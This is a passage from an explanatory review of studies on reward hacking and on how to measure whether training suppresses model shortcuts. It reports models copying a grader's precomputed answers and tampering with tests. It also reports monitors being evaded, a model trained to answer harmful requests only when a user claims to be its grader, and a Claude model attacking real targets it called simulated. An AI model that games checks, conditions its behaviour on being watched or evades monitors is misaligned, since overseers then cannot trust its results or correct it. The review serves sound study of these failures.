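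In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on standard and harder versions of the same tasks. Each model worked as an agent with a command line and Python, on jobs such as cleaning data or searching logs. Fixed rules searched the record of its actions for exploits, and a separate check decided whether the result was correct. In one run, OpenAI's o3 had to extract certain IDs from a 50-megabyte log. Doing this honestly takes about eight steps, but o3 found a file containing the grader's precomputed answers and copied them in two steps.

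The harder versions had more data, more decoys and tighter limits on time and memory, but the same exploits were available. Honest solutions took a median of 23 tool calls, compared with 12 on the standard versions. These are seven of the 13 models:

| Model | Task success | Exploit rate, standard | Exploit rate, harder | Expected from longer runs alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.0% |
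| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% | 1.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% | 7.3% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% | 12.6% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% | 21.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% | 24.9% |

All 13 models exploited more on the harder versions. Thaman argues that models turn to an exploit when it is simpler than the honest solution. But a longer run also gives a model more chances to come across one. The last column shows the rate we would expect if each tool call were equally likely to lead to an exploit on both versions. For o1, o3 and R1-Zero, longer runs would account for the whole increase.

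Longer runs alone would not explain the rise in DeepSeek-V3's shortcut rate. Three other models' rates also rose, from standard rates below 1% to between 3.4% and 4.1%, where longer runs alone would predict at most 1.7%. Difficulty itself probably contributed to the rise in all four models.

The two newer Claude models showed no exploits on the standard tasks, but their true rates could still be about 1%. Thaman's intervals are consistent with about 275 scored attempts per model, too few to rule out a rate that low. A true rate of 1% on the standard tasks would become 1.9% over the longer runs, slightly above Sonnet 4.5's rate on the harder tasks. Thaman also warns that neither Claude model's increase is statistically significant on its own.

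A difference between models can persist when tasks are harder to solve honestly. On the standard tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's exploit rate was 3.9% and its successor Sonnet 4.5's was zero. On the harder versions, the rates were 8.2% and 1.8%. If each model also made 275 attempts on the harder versions, the 95% interval for the 6.4-point difference is about 2.8 to 10.0 points. Sonnet 4.5's task success rate was only 2.2 points higher, less than the standard error of 3.0, so success rates alone would not have revealed the change. The two models differ in many ways, however, so the comparison can't identify which part of their training was responsible.

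The measured shortcut rate also depends on the length of the task. Thaman linked tasks into chains in which each step needs the previous step's results. Exploit rates were low for chains of one or two steps and rose sharply at five. The fifth step is the first whose result the agent can't check for itself. A developer who tests only short tasks could therefore measure a low rate in a model that takes shortcuts much more often on longer ones.

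### Easier problems during training

The difficulty of the training problems can also affect whether a model learns the shortcut. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, extended the LeetCode experiment in which Qwen3-4B learned to interfere with flawed tests. They trained it with GRPO for 400 steps and repeated every experiment with ten seeds. They used three training sets of 992 problems each, and the untrained model solved 20% of the hardest set, 38% of the middle one and 49% of the easiest.

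With no monitor, all ten runs on the hardest set ended in reward hacking, compared with six of ten on the easiest, where hacking also began about 70 steps later. To measure performance, Wong and colleagues closed the loophole and tested the trained models on a common set of problems. Even among runs that had hacked, those trained on the easiest set scored about 4 points higher than those trained on the hardest.

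Although ten seeds is a lot for an experiment of this kind, it is few for comparing shares of runs. If the difficulty of the problems made no difference, a split as uneven as ten against six would occur about 9% of the time. The evidence for the delay is stronger, with a p-value below 0.1%. Wong and colleagues also continued the runs on the easiest set to 800 steps and saw only minor changes, so the clean runs were not about to start hacking when training originally stopped.

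The way they classified runs may exaggerate the difference. A run counted as hacking if replies that exploited the loophole outnumbered correct ones, or if the model's accuracy collapsed. A run in which 30% of replies exploited the loophole would count as hacking if 20% were correct, but not if 49% were. A run classified as clean may therefore still contain many exploits, especially on easier problems, where more replies are correct.

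The arithmetic of GRPO suggests why easier problems might help without making the model resistant to exploits. An exploit that always passes is 80 percentage points ahead of an honest method that works 20% of the time, and 51 points ahead of one that works 49% of the time. With the smaller lead, training still favours the exploit, but less strongly. In some of the clean runs, the model may not have sampled the exploit often enough to learn it, and further training on harder problems might change that.

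### Less reward for the shortcut

Penalties can make training discourage exploits instead of encouraging them. In one set of runs, Wong and colleagues simulated a monitor that knew which replies were exploits but gave the wrong verdict on a random 10% of replies. A reply earned 3.0 for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiled, and lost 3.0 if the monitor flagged it.

| | Average reward without the monitor | Average reward with the monitor |
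|---|---|---|
| Exploit the tests | 3.5 | 0.8 |
| Attempt an honest solution | 1.55 | 1.25 |

The figures for honest work assume that 35% of honest attempts succeed, which is about the success rate at which hacking usually began. Without the monitor, exploiting the tests earns more than twice as much reward as honest work, but with the monitor it earns about a third less than honest work. A model that stops exploiting the tests under monitoring has learned to do what earns more reward. A low exploit rate during monitored training therefore doesn't show whether the model would still avoid the exploit if it became the more rewarding option again.

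Another experiment by Wong and colleagues provides better evidence. They trained Qwen3-4B to answer patients' medical questions that each ended with a suggested diagnosis. Half of the suggestions were wrong, and the model received half credit for agreeing with a wrong one, which counted as reward hacking. When they combined a more capable judging model, a stricter threshold and easier training questions, the hacking rate on held-out questions was 23.2 points lower than after training without a monitor. This matched the rate of models trained without the half credit, and accuracy did not fall.

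In that test, the model could still follow the misleading suggestions, and Wong and colleagues identified hacking from the content of the answers rather than from the monitor's flags. This rules out a lack of suggestions to follow, or hacking that the monitor missed, as the explanation for a fall. But the comparison is with a model that had learned to agree with patients during training, so it shows that the monitor prevented training from strengthening the habit, not that training removed a habit the model already had.

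### Fewer opportunities

Repairing a flawed test can reduce exploits without any training. Thaman made four changes to the benchmark's environment: restricting which files agents could read, randomising intermediate outputs, verifying each step, and protecting the files and programs used for grading. Each change reduced exploits on its own, and together they cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% of attempts (a fall of 5.7 points, with an interval of 4.8 to 6.6). Task success fell only slightly, from 83.2% to 82.8%.

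The 6.5% is higher than the 13 models' 4.6% average on the standard tasks, so it must cover a different mix of tasks or weight them differently. But both sides of the comparison used the same models, so the fall came entirely from the environment. When Thaman removed the folder with the precomputed answers, o3 solved the log task honestly. o3 itself had not changed, so it would presumably copy the answers again if the folder were put back.

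Repairing the environment is worthwhile, but it can mislead anyone measuring the effect of training. Suppose a developer tests a model, trains it, repairs a few leaks she has noticed and tests it again. She may credit the training with a fall in the shortcut rate that came from the repairs. To separate the two effects, she can test the model from before and after training in both the original and the repaired environment. If the trained model exploits the original environment as often as it did before training, the repairs caused the whole fall.

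### Two DeepSeek models in the same environment

Thaman also compared, in the same environment, two models that DeepSeek built from the same pretrained base. DeepSeek-V3 received mostly supervised training after that, while R1-Zero went directly to reinforcement learning. V3 exploited 0.6% of the tasks (95% interval 0.1% to 2.6%) and R1-Zero exploited 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%), a 13.3-point gap that sampling noise can't plausibly explain.

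V3, with a rate of 0.6%, and R1-Zero, with a rate of 13.9%, were trained separately from the same base model, so the gap between them doesn't show how much reinforcement learning changed the rate. Reinforcement learning may have raised R1-Zero's rate, supervised training may have lowered V3's, or both. Testing the base model would help in principle, but it might be unable to do the tasks without further training. Thaman therefore calls the comparison observational and treats it as strong evidence of an association between reinforcement learning and reward hacking.

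R1-Zero's rate was 11.7 to 15.1 points higher than V3's in all four families of tasks, so it's unlikely that one odd set of tasks produced the gap. But the same two models attempted all four families, so the gap could still come from something peculiar to those models. The rates for individual families are less reliable than the overall comparison. With roughly 70 attempts per family, a single exploit would be about 1.4%, so V3's reported rates of 0.4% to 0.8% can't be simple shares of attempts.

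Thaman finds a difference in the same direction at other companies. At OpenAI, for example, the rate was 0.9% for GPT-4o and 6.8% to 11.8% for the reasoning models. The Anthropic pair is weaker evidence because Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Thaman treats as more focused on reasoning than Sonnet 4.5, is also the older model. Improvements in Anthropic's later training could explain Claude 3.7 Sonnet's higher rate equally well.

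R1-Zero had many more exploits than V3, but its success rate was, if anything, higher (81.2% of tasks, compared with 77.8%). It is therefore unsafe to assume that the exploit rate will fall just because performance improves, although this evidence doesn't show that reinforcement learning always increases exploits.

### A fall on one test and a rise on another

The result can depend on the choice of test even when the detector and the environment stay the same. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) first trained versions of gpt-oss-20b, a 20-billion-parameter model from OpenAI, to follow a written constitution that included a rule against gaming evaluations. The "assigned-rules" version learned that the rules bind it because the constitution assigns them, while the "value-grounded" version learned to derive the rules from American interests.

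As a control for experiments that deliberately rewarded hacking, they gave both versions 50 steps of reinforcement learning on ordinary bug-fixing tasks. The training software restored the original tests before grading, so editing the tests earned nothing. Afterwards, Khursheed and colleagues measured hacking in three ways:

- *Impossible-SWEbench* contains software problems whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. The hacking rate fell in both versions.
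- *Impossible-LiveCodeBench* applies the same idea to shorter programming problems. The rate stayed at 0.5% in the assigned-rules version and rose to 6.4% in the value-grounded one.
- *School of Reward Hacks* consists mostly of writing tasks with a crude scoring rule, such as a thank-you note scored by counting words like "grateful". The rate for the assigned-rules version rose from 23% to 30%.

The same training therefore lowered one measured rate and raised another in the assigned-rules model. The rise is larger than sampling noise, since School of Reward Hacks has 1,073 tasks and the 95% interval for the change is about 3 to 11 points. The 6.4% is 13 hacks in 204 tasks, with an interval of 3.8% to 10.6%. Each version went through this training only once, so another run might give a different pattern.

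The fall on Impossible-SWEbench has at least two possible explanations. Training may have taught the models that tampering with tests is useless, which would count as suppression of that method. Or the models may have become worse at cheating. An attempt counts as a hack only if it passes the contradictory tests, so a failed attempt to cheat is scored the same as no attempt. Counting failed attempts separately would distinguish the two explanations.

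The rule against gaming evaluations also had different effects on different tests. In another experiment, Khursheed and colleagues trained the models on programming tasks that rewarded hacking, mixed with either ordinary conversations or questions graded by the constitution. With the constitution questions, the two versions hacked on 26% and 24% of the School of Reward Hacks writing tasks, compared with 37% for both with ordinary conversations. The constitution questions did not reduce hacking on the two sets of impossible programming tasks, so a developer who tested only the writing tasks would have thought the rule was working.

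A low shortcut rate can also rise quickly with further training. The assigned-rules version hacked on one in 204 Impossible-LiveCodeBench tasks (0.5%), but after 50 steps of training that rewarded hacking, its average rate was 52%. The original gpt-oss-20b, without the constitution, went from 3% to 38% under the same training. So even a genuine near-zero rate may last only until later training rewards the shortcut.

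### A weaker detector

When the measured rate fell in all these experiments, the models were at least taking fewer shortcuts as the testers defined them. The measured rate can also fall when the true rate hasn't changed. Suppose a model takes the shortcut in 20% of its replies both before and after training, and a judge wrongly flags 5% of the honest replies each time. The judge catches 80% of the shortcuts before training but only 40% afterwards, because the model's replies have changed. The measured rate then falls from 20% to 12%.

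| Per 100 replies | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts the judge catches | 16 | 8 |
| Shortcuts the judge misses | 4 | 12 |
| Honest replies the judge flags | 4 | 4 |
| Measured rate | 20% | 12% |

The measured rate falls by 8 points with no change in behaviour. If the developer corrects for the judge's errors using the error rates from before training, the apparent fall is even larger, because the corrected rate after training is 9.3%. With the right error rates, the corrected rate is 20%.

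She can discover the problem by reading a sample of the replies the judge did not flag. If she read 200 from before training and 200 from after, she would expect to find about 10 shortcuts in the first set and 27 in the second. Reading only the flagged replies would help much less, because the share that are real shortcuts falls only from 80% to 67%.

A hand-checked sample of unflagged runs has to be large enough to detect the shortcut rates of interest. Thaman checked 50 such runs and found no missed exploits. At 95% confidence, up to 5.8% of unflagged runs could still contain one. That is higher than the measured exploit rate of most of the models, and Thaman describes the reported rates as lower bounds.

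Khursheed and colleagues found that a monitor can catch a smaller share of one model's hacks than of another's. After the training that rewarded hacking, the researchers gave transcripts of known hacks to monitoring models, each set to wrongly flag 2% of honest transcripts. When Claude Haiku 4.5 saw only the actions, not the reasoning, it caught 86% of the original model's hacks on Impossible-LiveCodeBench and 61% of those by the models trained on a constitution. If both kinds of model hacked on 20% of tasks, their hacking rates as measured by this monitor would be about 19% and 14%, including false positives.

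Detection can get worse even when a model conceals nothing. On Impossible-SWEbench, the monitors also caught fewer hacks by the models trained on a constitution. But on the 70 tasks where every model hacked, they caught each model's hacks about equally often. Most of the gap came from which tasks each model hacked on, since some hacks are harder to recognise. Ordinary training could shift the mix of tasks in the same way, which would lower the measured rate.

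A judge's good performance before training also doesn't guarantee that it will catch shortcuts during training. Wong and colleagues found that models trained against a monitor sometimes learned to evade it. They used several judging models that had scored similarly on a benchmark before training, but when the loophole was closed, the trained models' accuracy ranged from 12.7% with one judge to 19.4% with another.

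The same concern applies when a company compares successive models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the model has a similar overall rate of misaligned behaviour to its predecessor, but is better at completing suspicious side tasks without being noticed by automated monitors. The second result is a reason to measure a monitor's detection rate again for each new model, although it concerns what the model can do when tested for this ability and is not evidence that it hid anything in the other tests.

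### Behaviour that depends on signs of a grader

A perfectly accurate detector would still miss a shortcut that the model takes only outside the test. OpenAI describes *reward-seeking* as behaviour that depends on what the model believes its grader rewards. The grader might be used in training, evaluation or monitoring after release. A reward-seeking model could avoid a shortcut wherever it expects the grader to penalise it, and still take that shortcut elsewhere.

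Khursheed and colleagues trained a model to show an extreme example of behaviour that depends on a cue about grading. They rewarded gpt-oss-20b for answering harmful requests when the user began the message by claiming to be one of the model's graders, and penalised it for answering the same requests when the claim was absent. Midway through training, the model also answered up to a third of the requests that lacked the claim. By the end, it answered fewer than 1% of those requests and 96% of the requests that included the claim.

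A tester who used only the ordinary requests would have seen the harmful answers almost vanish during the second half of training, while the model was learning to give them more reliably when the cue was present. This was a single run, and the reward was designed to create that split. A shortcut in ordinary training would rarely have such a clean trigger. But the experiment shows that the measured rate of a behaviour can fall because the model has learned *when* to produce it, and a test that never includes the right cue can't detect this.

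There is some evidence that ordinary training encourages sensitivity to graders. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports that reward-seeking tended to increase over a production run of reinforcement learning, and that it was substantially higher in models trained to hack rewards than in the unmodified versions. The paper predicts that the gap between supervised and unsupervised behaviour will widen as training continues to grow, though this is a forecast rather than a measurement.

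The geometry developer can check for this with counterfactual pairs that differ only in signs of grading. She could give the model the same conflict questions once in a benchmark format and once as a student's requests for homework help. If the shortcut rate is 15% in the benchmark format and 35% in the homework format, most of the original fall from 40% depended on the format. A similar rate in both would be reassuring, but only about the signs of grading she varied.

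Companies with far more elaborate tests can still miss serious behaviour. Anthropic's assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents describes one in which a Claude model argued that its real targets were simulated and went on attacking them. The company acknowledges that its audits before release had not revealed misalignment that severe. It found that biased reasoning had become less common across successive models and suspects that changes to its training environments are responsible, but it could not identify a single root cause. Its new tests before release include a hacking exercise deliberately misconfigured so that no solution exists within the permitted targets. A model that reports success on it must have broken the rules or made the success up.

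## When does an accuracy gain count as evidence of suppression?

A high score can rule out a high shortcut rate if the shortcut often fails on that test. Suppose the geometry model gets 90% of the developer's conflict questions right. It can't have followed the wording on more than 10% of them, because following the wording gives the wrong answer to every conflict question.

### How accuracy limits the shortcut rate

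Let q be the highest accuracy that attempts using the shortcut can reach on the test. Those attempts fail at least 1 − q of the time, so they account for errors on at least s(1 − q) of all attempts. This can't exceed the model's total error rate, 1 − A, so

s ≤ (1 − A) / (1 − q)

For a model that scores 90%, the limits are:

| Highest accuracy of the shortcut | Highest possible shortcut rate |
|---|---|
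| 0% | 10% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 75% | 40% |
| 90% or more | no limit |

The formula gives a useful limit only if the model scores higher than the shortcut could. The scoring must also be reliable, because q is 100% if the verifier always accepts the shortcut's answers, even wrong ones.

Blind accuracy before training may be too low a value for q, since training can improve guessing. The model may also choose when to guess. Suppose the wording points to the right answer on half of the questions. If the model can't tell which half, q is 50% and the limit is 20%. If it can tell, it could follow the wording only where that works, and the formula would give no limit. A weaker limit of 60% would still hold, because the model can follow the wording on at most the 50% of questions where the wording works plus the 10% that the model gets wrong. On a conflict test the wording never works, so both calculations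 give 10%.

Ye and colleagues' coordinate scenes come close to this ideal, because guessing without the image almost never works. Their model scored 87.5% after training with real images, so it can have answered at most about 12.5% of questions without using the image. Zhong and colleagues' model scored higher on ExploreToM, at 94.3%, but three simple rules achieve 91% there. The model could have used those rules on up to 63% of questions according to the formula, or up to 97% according to the weaker limit.

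### From a limit to a fall

An upper limit on the shortcut rate after training shows that the rate fell only if the limit is below the rate measured before training. On the developer's 200 conflict questions, the earlier rate was 40%. If accuracy on the same questions is now 90%, the shortcut rate is at most 10%, so it has fallen by at least 30 points. Given sampling noise, the true accuracy could be as low as 85%, which raises the limit to 15%, and the earlier rate could have been as low as 33%. The fall would still be about 18 points. If accuracy were only 55%, the limit would be 45%, and the developer could not conclude that the rate had fallen.

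Accuracy on the conflict questions gives only an upper limit on how often the model follows the wording. If accuracy rises from 50% to 90%, that limit drops from 50% to 10%, but the model might have followed the wording on 5% of questions both before and after training and made its other mistakes by misreading angles. To show that training reduced the rate, the developer needs to have measured it directly before training.

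Accuracy on ordinary benchmarks rarely gives a useful upper limit on how often a model takes shortcuts. Suppose accuracy rises from 58% to 71% on questions where guessing from the wording is right at most 45% of the time. The model now gets 29% of questions wrong, and guessing fails at least 55% of the time, so the model could still be guessing on as many as 0.29 / 0.55 = 53% of questions.

Any limit applies only to the test that produced it, so a low one on a conflict test doesn't carry over to ordinary questions.

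### How much should a gain change her mind?

Where accuracy gives no useful limit, a gain can still be weak evidence of suppression. Its strength depends on the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the gain if training suppressed the shortcut divided by its probability if training did not.

Suppose the probability of an accuracy gain is 0.8 if training suppressed shortcuts and 0.6 if it didn't, and the developer initially considers suppression 50% likely. Out of 200 such cases, 100 would involve suppression, and 80 of those would show a gain. Of the other 100, 60 would also show a gain. The probability of suppression given a gain is therefore 80 / 140, or 57%. If she had started at 20%, the gain would raise her estimate only to 25%.

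With the same figures, the absence of a gain would be more informative than a gain. It would occur in 20 of the 100 cases with suppression and 40 of the 100 without, which would lower the probability of suppression from 50% to 33%.

The 0.6 probability of a gain without suppression may be too low, since reinforcement learning usually raises scores and even models trained on black images improved. If it were 0.75, a gain would raise the probability of suppression only to 52%. Suppression might also make a gain less likely if the shortcut works well on the test. If the probability of a gain were 0.3 with suppression and 0.6 without it, a gain would be evidence against suppression and would lower its probability to 33%.

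Gains on several benchmarks are weaker evidence of suppression than they seem. If each gain has a probability of 0.8 with suppression and 0.6 without it, it would take 11 independent gains to raise the probability of suppression from 50% to 95%. Gains on similar benchmarks aren't independent, because the same improvement in mathematics or formatting can produce all of them. A gain on a single test where gains are unlikely without suppression is much stronger evidence. If the probabilities on that test were 0.8 and 0.1, one gain would raise the probability of suppression from 50% to 89%.

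### Penalising needless searches

Yang and colleagues measured both accuracy and shortcut use when they penalised unnecessary tool calls. They had GPT-5 Nano judge each call from the question, the tool and the input, and told it to count a call as necessary only if a competent model could not answer correctly without the tool. Using Python for simple arithmetic was therefore penalised.

The table compares training with and without this penalty. Extra searches are the difference in search rate between problems with and without the cue, and the accuracies are for problems with the cue.

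| Cue and test | Extra searches, no penalty | Extra searches, penalty | Accuracy, no penalty | Accuracy, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index label, GSM8K | +39.2 points | 0.0 | 83.0% | 92.8% |
| Web-index label, DeepMath | +19.9 | 0.0 | 53.4% | 55.2% |
| Reference tag, GSM8K | +20.1 | +0.1 | 86.4% | 92.0% |
| Reference tag, DeepMath | +7.7 | +0.2 | 56.4% | 58.6% |
| Answer-tag instruction, GSM8K | +9.5 | +0.3 | 81.6% | 91.8% |
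| Answer-tag instruction, DeepMath | +21.7 | 0.0 | 48.8% | 55.2% |

In every row, the penalty nearly eliminated the extra searches, and accuracy was higher with the penalty than without it. Each figure comes from one training run, but the pattern was the same for three cues.

The accuracy gains don't reliably indicate how much the shortcut shrank. On GSM8K, the answer-tag instruction had the largest gain in accuracy (10.2 points) but the smallest drop in extra searches (9.2 points). With the web-index label on DeepMath, extra searches fell by 19.9 points while accuracy rose by only 1.8 points, a gain that could easily be noise on a test of about 500 questions.

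The untrained model searched on only 0.1% of the GSM8K problems with the web-index label. The penalty therefore prevented training from creating a habit of searching, and the experiment doesn't show that the penalty could remove an existing one.

It's also unclear whether the model learned to ignore the cue or just stopped searching. With the penalty, it hardly ever searched on mathematics problems, whether or not there was a cue. Yang and colleagues report results for this training only on mathematics, where a model that had stopped searching entirely would look just as good. Its search rate on factual questions would show which happened.

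### Training on counterexamples

In *Stable but Wrong*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) reduced a habit that their model already had. The model was an image classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and they used supervised training instead of reinforcement learning. After ordinary training, they continued training it with a faint 4 × 4-pixel patch in the corner of every automobile picture, so the model could recognise automobiles by the patch.

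To measure this shortcut, they added the patch to test pictures of other things. The model's prediction changed on 33.5% of them, compared with 1.2% for a matched model trained without the patch.

They then trained the model on new pictures. Half were counterexamples, which showed other things with the patch but kept their true labels, and half were automobiles without the patch. The share of predictions that changed fell from 33.5% to 10.1%, and accuracy on automobiles rose from 48.3% to 80.5%.

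A control run used the same pictures and labels without the patch. The share of changed predictions fell by 23.4 points with the counterexamples and by 8.7 points in the control, so more than a third of the improvement would have happened without any evidence against the shortcut. The counterexamples reduced the share by 14.6 points more than the control did (95% interval 12.0 to 17.7), and they did better in all five seeds.

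The rise in accuracy couldn't have shown this, because seeing more automobiles without the patch could help the model recognise them even if the patch still misled it on other pictures. The shortcut also partly remained. The counterexamples had removed about 72% of the model's excess sensitivity to the patch, but at 10.1% its sensitivity was still more than eight times that of the matched model.

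### Rewarding the use of evidence

Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, report that accuracy and the use of evidence rose together. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, sometimes several times per question. Such a model can ignore what a search returns, so they had another model check whether the reasoning after each search drew on the results. Their method, VERITAS, gives the usual reward for a correct answer and a small extra reward for passing this check.

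The table shows averages over seven sets of questions. Accuracy is the share of answers that exactly match the reference.

| Reward | Accuracy | Reasoning that uses the search results |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 43.1% | 60.8% |
| Correct answers and format | 43.6% | 36.3% |
| Correct answers and evidence, from the start | 43.3% | 76.6% |
| Correct answers and evidence, phased in | 44.7% | 69.7% |

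Zhou and colleagues recommend the version in the last row. Both of its figures are higher than those in the first row, and three more runs with different seeds scored between 44.2% and 44.6%.

But the other rows show that the two measures don't have to move together. Adding a reward for correct formatting raised accuracy by 0.5 points, while the use of search results fell by 24.5 points. The second and third rows differ by only 0.3 points in accuracy but by 40.3 points in the use of evidence.

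The same judging model supplied both the training reward and the final evidence scores, so a model could raise its score by learning what satisfies the judge. Zhou and colleagues suspect that this happened when they used the evidence reward from the start. The judge agreed with a person on 91 of 100 examples, but those examples came from a model that had not been trained on the judge's scores. A different judge or new human labels would show how much of the rise is real.

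### Equal accuracy with and without the shortcut

In *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning*, Shin, Kim and Kim (2026) compared two kinds of supervised training that reached nearly the same accuracy. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on short clips of everyday actions, with multiple-choice questions such as whether someone pushes an object left or right. They had first removed the questions that the untrained model could reliably answer from the text alone.

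The VETO method tries to stop training from creating new ways to answer from the text. It first runs the untrained model on questions without the video and records the directions in its internal activations that the text mainly occupies, which are about 7% of the total. After each training step, it removes the part of the update that would change how the model responds along those directions. The model keeps its existing ability to use text, but training can add little to it.

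The researchers then tested the models on new clips of the same kind and on Perception Test, which has different videos and questions. The results for trained models are averages over three seeds.

| Training | Clips, with video | Clips, text only | Perception Test, with video | Perception Test, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 19.3% | 61.1% | 21.3% |
| Ordinary | 89.6% | 49.8% | 61.1% | 38.3% |
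| VETO | 89.2% | 25.3% | 64.3% | 26.2% |

The two trained models' accuracy on the clips differs by 0.4 points with the video, which is no more than the variation between seeds, but by 24.5 points without it. A stricter version of VETO scored 89.5% with the video and 20.4% without it. Ordinary training with shuffled answer options scored 89.4% with the video and 49.4% without it. A developer who compared these four methods only by their accuracy with the video would have no reason to prefer the ones that limited the shortcut.

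Ordinary training left accuracy on Perception Test unchanged at 61.1%, but accuracy from text alone rose by 17.0 points. On five other benchmarks not used in training, text-only accuracy rose every time, by 4.0 to 13.5 points, while accuracy with the video rose on four and fell on one.

Shin and colleagues tested how much the model relied on the video by supplying it but blocking the connections that carry video information into the model's processing of the text. On Perception Test, the model with ordinary training kept 45.7% of its right answers, compared with 25.2% for the untrained model and 26.3% for VETO. Right answers lost under this block must have depended on the video, so at least 54% of the right answers after ordinary training did.

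Shin and colleagues also found that, after ordinary training, the model was very confident in its answers even without the video. They conclude that the text had already determined its answer. That conclusion is too strong for the clips, where adding the video raised accuracy from 49.8% to 89.6%, so it must have changed the answers to at least 39.8% of the questions.

VETO's 3.2-point lead on Perception Test suggests, but doesn't prove, that the shortcut did some harm. VETO restricts every new use of text, including legitimate ones, and might instead help by protecting language skills that ordinary training damages. Blocking the same number of random directions gave 62.1% with the video and 35.2% without it, so the benefit depends on which directions VETO blocks. But this control can't separate the two explanations, since both concern how the model handles text.

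### Did training stop the model from guessing?

In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) infer from accuracy gains that GRPO reduced a model's reliance on text. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write four kinds of question about each of 540 images. Three kinds build on an existing question or on simpler questions about the image, and the fourth is based on the image alone. They trained Qwen3.5-4B separately on each kind and tested it on 100 held-out images.

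The last column below gives the highest possible shortcut rate from the formula, assuming that guesses from the text are right at most 9% of the time.

| Source of the question | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Highest possible shortcut rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | 22.2% | 39.3% | 67% |
| Simpler questions, written together | 26.1% | 49.4% | 56% |
| Original and simpler questions | 34.0% | 60.7% | 43% |
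| Image alone | 21.5% | 39.3% | 67% |

The 9% comes from a control in which Singla and colleagues gave six untrained models the questions without the images. Accuracy was between about 1% and 9%. Guessing at that level can't produce gains of 17 to 27 points, so if guessing remained this poor after training, the models must have used the images for most of the additional right answers.

That still doesn't show that the model guessed less often. Nearly all guesses on these questions are wrong, so accuracy mostly reflects how well the model does when it looks at the image. The model might have guessed on 40% of questions both before and after training and become much better at the other 60%. This is consistent with the limits in the table, and Singla and colleagues did not measure how often the model guessed before training.

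The no-image test is worth repeating on the trained model, since Qwen3.5-4B was not among the six models. It would show whether training had made the model better at guessing. But it could hardly show that the model guessed less often, because accuracy without the image was probably close to zero from the start. A better measure of that is how often the model gives the same answer with and without the image, right or wrong.

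Better formatting may also explain part of the gain, as Singla and colleagues acknowledge. Up to 30% of the reward was for a well-formed reply. They give more weight to a second test of 200 questions, mostly from six other benchmarks, on which accuracy rose from 40.9% to between 48.6% and 58.4%. But they extracted answers by the same rule in both tests, so a habit of finishing replies properly would raise accuracy in both. A separate score for the 40 questions that specifically target reliance on text would be more relevant than the combined score.

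To help explain the gains, Singla and colleagues could add a blind-trained control by repeating the training with gray images and testing the resulting model with the real ones. If this model improved almost as much as the original, the gains would mostly reflect formatting, reasoning or familiarity with the questions. If it improved very little, the original model must have needed the real images to learn. Even then, the original might have learned to read images better without guessing any less.

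### A design that isolates suppression

Suppose the geometry developer wants to know whether 500 training questions with misleading wording stop her model from following the wording. She trains two versions from the same starting model with the same settings. For the first, she adds the 500 questions to her usual training data. For the second, she adds the same questions rewritten in neutral wording. Both versions get the same amount of training and the same diagrams, so any consistent difference between them must come from the misleading wording.

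For the conflict test, she takes ordinary questions that she didn't use in training and redraws each diagram so that the right answer changes but the wording still suggests the old one. The altered questions look ordinary, so the model has little reason to treat them differently. She then measures the share of answers that follow the wording and subtracts the share expected by chance.

Suppose the rate is 40% for the starting model, 44% after training with neutral wording and 18% after training with misleading wording. Compared with neutral wording, the misleading wording lowered the rate by 26 points. Of those, 22 are a drop from the starting model's rate, and the other 4 are an increase that the misleading wording prevented. Without the starting model's rate, she couldn't tell whether she had weakened an existing habit or only prevented a new one.

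She repeats both kinds of training with six seeds and compares the two versions for each seed. If the misleading wording had no effect, all six differences would have the same sign only about 3% of the time. With five seeds, this would happen about 6% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold for a two-sided test.

If the six differences average 26 points with a standard deviation of 6, the 95% interval is about 19.7 to 32.3 points. The whole interval is above a suppression threshold of 15 points but not above one of 25, so the researcher has to choose the threshold before training.

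If the model followed the wording less often because it read the diagrams instead, it should also get more of the conflict questions right. If its accuracy on these questions stays flat while the rate of following the wording falls by 26 points, the model may have replaced the shortcut with another one that the test doesn't count.
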